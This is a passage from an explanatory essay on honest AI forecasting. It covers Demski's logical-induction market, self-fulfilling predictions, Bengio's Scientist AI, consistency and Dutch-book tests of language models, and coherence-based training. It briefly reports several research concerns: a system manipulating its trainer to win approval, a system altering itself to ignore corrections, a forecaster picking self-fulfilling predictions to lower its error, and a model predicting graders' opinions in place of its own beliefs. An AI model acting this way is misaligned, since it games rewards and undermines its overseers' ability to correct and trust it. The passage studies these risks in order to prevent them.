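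Demski presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The trainer still has to notice a bad hypothesis before she can bet against it, and a hypothesis with enough influence might manipulate her into supporting it. He therefore wants the system to learn which feedback is legitimate, so that it gives no weight to approval it could get by manipulation. But a system with a mistaken idea of legitimacy might alter itself to ignore real corrections. He leaves open both this problem and the question of what a market with complete feedback could provably learn.

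One reader objected that logical induction is about beliefs, while a system's willingness to accept correction is about desires. Being able to make a system believe that the sky is green didn't seem to the reader to make it safer. Demski replied that quantities in the market can represent desires, and that beliefs are a kind of decision because they affect the world once somebody acts on them.

The same reader also worried that edits would conflict with the learning process. If a trainer inserts a false belief about how to make bioweapons while training still rewards accurate predictions, training may bypass the edit. In the market, an inserted trader with limited money will lose it by backing a sentence that the judge rejects. The worry is less serious for sentences that no evidence will contradict, such as the one about tampering. The reader accepted that an edit also does no harm to accuracy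 when several different predictions would each come true if the system made them.

### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A system that acts on its own expectations will stand up if it expects to stand up and stay seated if it expects to stay seated, so either prediction is accurate. Forecasts that people act on can work the same way. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that a bank has a 10% chance of failing. Depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 10%. If the forecaster instead announces 98%, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 98%.

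Rewarding accuracy can favour the worse outcome. The expected squared error of an accurate forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.02 for the 98% forecast. A forecaster that chose its announcements to minimise its error would therefore announce 98% and start the bank run. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor could in principle choose among self-fulfilling answers this way. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), this could happen even if all the training data are historical, because a model might learn to search for high-scoring predictions and keep doing so once it can influence events.

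*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor's score is its lead over a rival, neither gains by making the world easier to predict, because that helps both equally. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* proposes that the system report a set of values, which for the bank would include both 10% and 98%. This is more honest than reporting either number alone, but someone else must then decide what to announce to depositors.

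Other forecasts become wrong because they are announced. If drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam, the jam may not happen, and there may be no correct forecast to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that suitable conditional predictions make a correct forecast possible again. For example, the forecaster could give the chance of a jam for each possible number of cars on the road, since the announcement doesn't change those chances.

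Demski thinks a system trained to ignore the effects of its predictions would be relatively safe in some respects, but could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies if it were widely trusted. He thinks the system should tell its users when each of several predictions would come true if it made them, leave the important choices to them, and take some responsibility for the choices it can't avoid.

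### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the nonprofit LawZero, proposed a more detailed design for an honest predictor, called Scientist AI. It addresses the problem of learning from the writing of people who contradict one another.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers a model trained on text from two groups of authors. Half the text comes from authors who assert a claim, half comes from authors who deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 70% when asked in one style and 30% when asked in the other. A trader can then buy a bet on the claim for 30 cents, sell it for 70 and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the gap, because the model already predicts correctly what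 each group would write.

Scientist AI, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "someone said X" from "X is true". The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it states direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proved statements as facts, and records nearly everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whenever a source asserts X, the system must also consider "X is true" as a possible explanation for the assertion.

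Suppose a new drug has an even chance of working. An independent researcher would report success 90% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, so her report of success raises the probability that it works to 75%. The manufacturer would praise the drug either way, so its praise leaves the probability unchanged. If a large trial later shows that the drug doesn't work, the AI system should also trust the researcher less. This is close to what Demski wants from training, since each statement is weighted by its strength as evidence and remains open to correction.

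The system estimates the probability that X is true by approximating Bayes' rule, starting from a broad prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the system from acquiring aims of its own, so training never rewards a prediction for what happens after the prediction is released. Separate code withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

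Their treatment of self-fulfilling predictions follows the same division. Write Q for the system's probability. A forecast q should satisfy

q = Q(event | the system announces q)

where the announcement counts as an action whose effects the system has to predict. For the bank, both 10% and 98% meet this condition. The separate code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as a preference for the safer forecast. If no value meets the condition, it can choose one that comes close. Someone still has to choose, but the choice no longer depends on hidden incentives inside the predictor.

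The main safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by

C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones at any given level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would need many coordinated errors, which makes R small, and that training has no reason to seek out such errors, which keeps C small. They don't report measured values for either number. The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

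Scientist AI has the usual difficulties of Bayesian methods. Its theory requires the hypotheses to include a correct model of the world. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific theory. The ideal answer also assumes logical omniscience. Bengio and colleagues assume that a real system approaches this ideal as it computes more, and they leave measuring the remaining uncertainty to future work. Logical induction was designed for that kind of uncertainty, so the two theories could complement each other.

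The plan also does not settle moral questions. The system could record that somebody said "killing the patient is wrong" without taking a position on whether it is. Bengio and colleagues say the system is not guaranteed to converge to moral truth, and that their accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Even if moral claims are definitely true or false, a shared upbringing might explain what people say about the surgeon just as well as a moral fact would. The system's verdict would then depend heavily on its prior.

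Critics also doubt that a predictor would report what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system thinks most probable, and warns that rewarding true answers does not necessarily produce honest ones. For example, if human graders supply the labels, a system could score perfectly by predicting their opinions. Scientist AI reduces this danger by making the system reason through explicit statements and give each one a probability. Bengio and colleagues concede that this might still miss beliefs the system can't put into words.

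In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, that the predictor could first serve as a check on other companies' AI agents. He said it could later become an agent itself by estimating how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. The published theorem doesn't cover such agents. Bengio also expects the method to be more capable. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, leading companies would be investing in the method. Bengio replied that competition keeps them focused on small improvements, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale model would cost billions, so critics fear that it will arrive too late.

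### What a trader could win from a language model

Researchers can already measure how far language models are from coherent beliefs, without waiting for anyone to settle the questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models separately about related events and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning from the answers. They used ten rules of probability. One is that a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, and another is that

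P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

In the market, a trader makes about one cent from a model that gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, and any larger profit counted as a failure. Most models were tested on 5,000 groups of questions drawn from forecasting websites and news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation test more than half the time.

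They then compared these results with the models' accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Models that lost less to the trader tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlation was 0.92 and 0.71 for the rule about conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, the simplest test, so passing that test was weak evidence of accuracy. Part of the correlation may exist only because more capable models do better at both tasks.

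Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from violations of a particular consistency rule. This reduced violations of that rule, but it didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. A model that always answers 50% also passes several of the consistency tests, so they warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without learning about the world.

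There is a mathematical reason to expect a small benefit from making forecasts coherent. Suppose a model gives 60% to both a claim and its negation. The squared errors add up to 0.52 whichever is true, and moving both forecasts to 50%, so that they sum to 100%, reduces the total to 0.50. Dragonevskiy extends a known proof that moving to the nearest coherent forecasts always reduces the total. But the guarantee covers the total error across all the related questions, not the error on the one question somebody cares about. If one forecast was good and the other was bad, moving both to the middle makes the good one worse.

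Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's set of related forecasts. They asked 15 models about the next day's returns for 100 pairs of a stock and a date. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two ranges together. The average profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. More coherent models were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the differences in accuracy were much smaller.

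In further tests on the most coherent of these models, irrelevant remarks in the question could increase the profit about tenfold. Even a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Asking about all 14 possible events at once almost eliminated the profit, so the model could produce coherent answers when it saw the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

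The best evidence for Demski's emphasis on arguments comes from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had GPT-5.1 forecast each question along with several related ones, then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. The table compares this method with other ways of revising the same forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

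| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where forecasts should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that completely removed these violations did less for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning helps identify which. But their training also used the real outcomes of past questions, so the model had an outside judge to learn good reasoning from.

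Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced a model's consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although nobody had trained the model for consistency.

### Training on coherence alone

Dragonevskiy tried the reverse and trained a small language model against a trader. In the first experiment, training taught the model some facts but did not penalize false answers to the questions the trader bet on. The trader's typical profit on negations fell to about a hundredth of its level in ordinary training. But two of the four runs collapsed. The model either gave everything a probability of 50% or became extremely confident in answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

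Adding a penalty for wrong answers to questions with known answers largely fixed this. Eight of ten runs stayed stable, the profit remained close to zero, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the trader. With a larger model, one of four runs still collapsed on facts. The models were small and the claims simple, but the results show that rewarding agreement without any source of truth is dangerous.

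Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results without an answer key. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, takes a model that has read a great deal of text but has had no further training, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score on

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

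This method reached 77.0% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with this method and one with high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the first did better on conversation and safety, and the second on mathematics and code.

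Logical consistency can't explain this success. Suppose the model must label "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests", along with the reverse of each. It would be consistent to label both statements true and their reverses false, or the other way round. The model labels the two statements true because of what it has learned from human writing. Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made only a moderate difference on the test of misconceptions, but on the helpfulness task the model then almost always gave every example the same label.

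The text from which the model originally learned therefore still acts as an outside judge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this reading. It explains coherence training as a way of staying close to the original model, and describes the process as only partly unsupervised. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

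The method also needs truth to be the most prominent pattern in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related techniques, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute, on data where other patterns were more prominent. In one test, they added a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, whether or not that solution was right. In another, the models had to judge whether politicians' statements were accurate, but most methods detected the statements' political leaning instead. Combining several methods helped only partly.

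Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores, but none of the techniques did this reliably. A system that trained itself to give coherent answers about the surgeon might likewise become confident of a verdict just because it is prominent in human writing.
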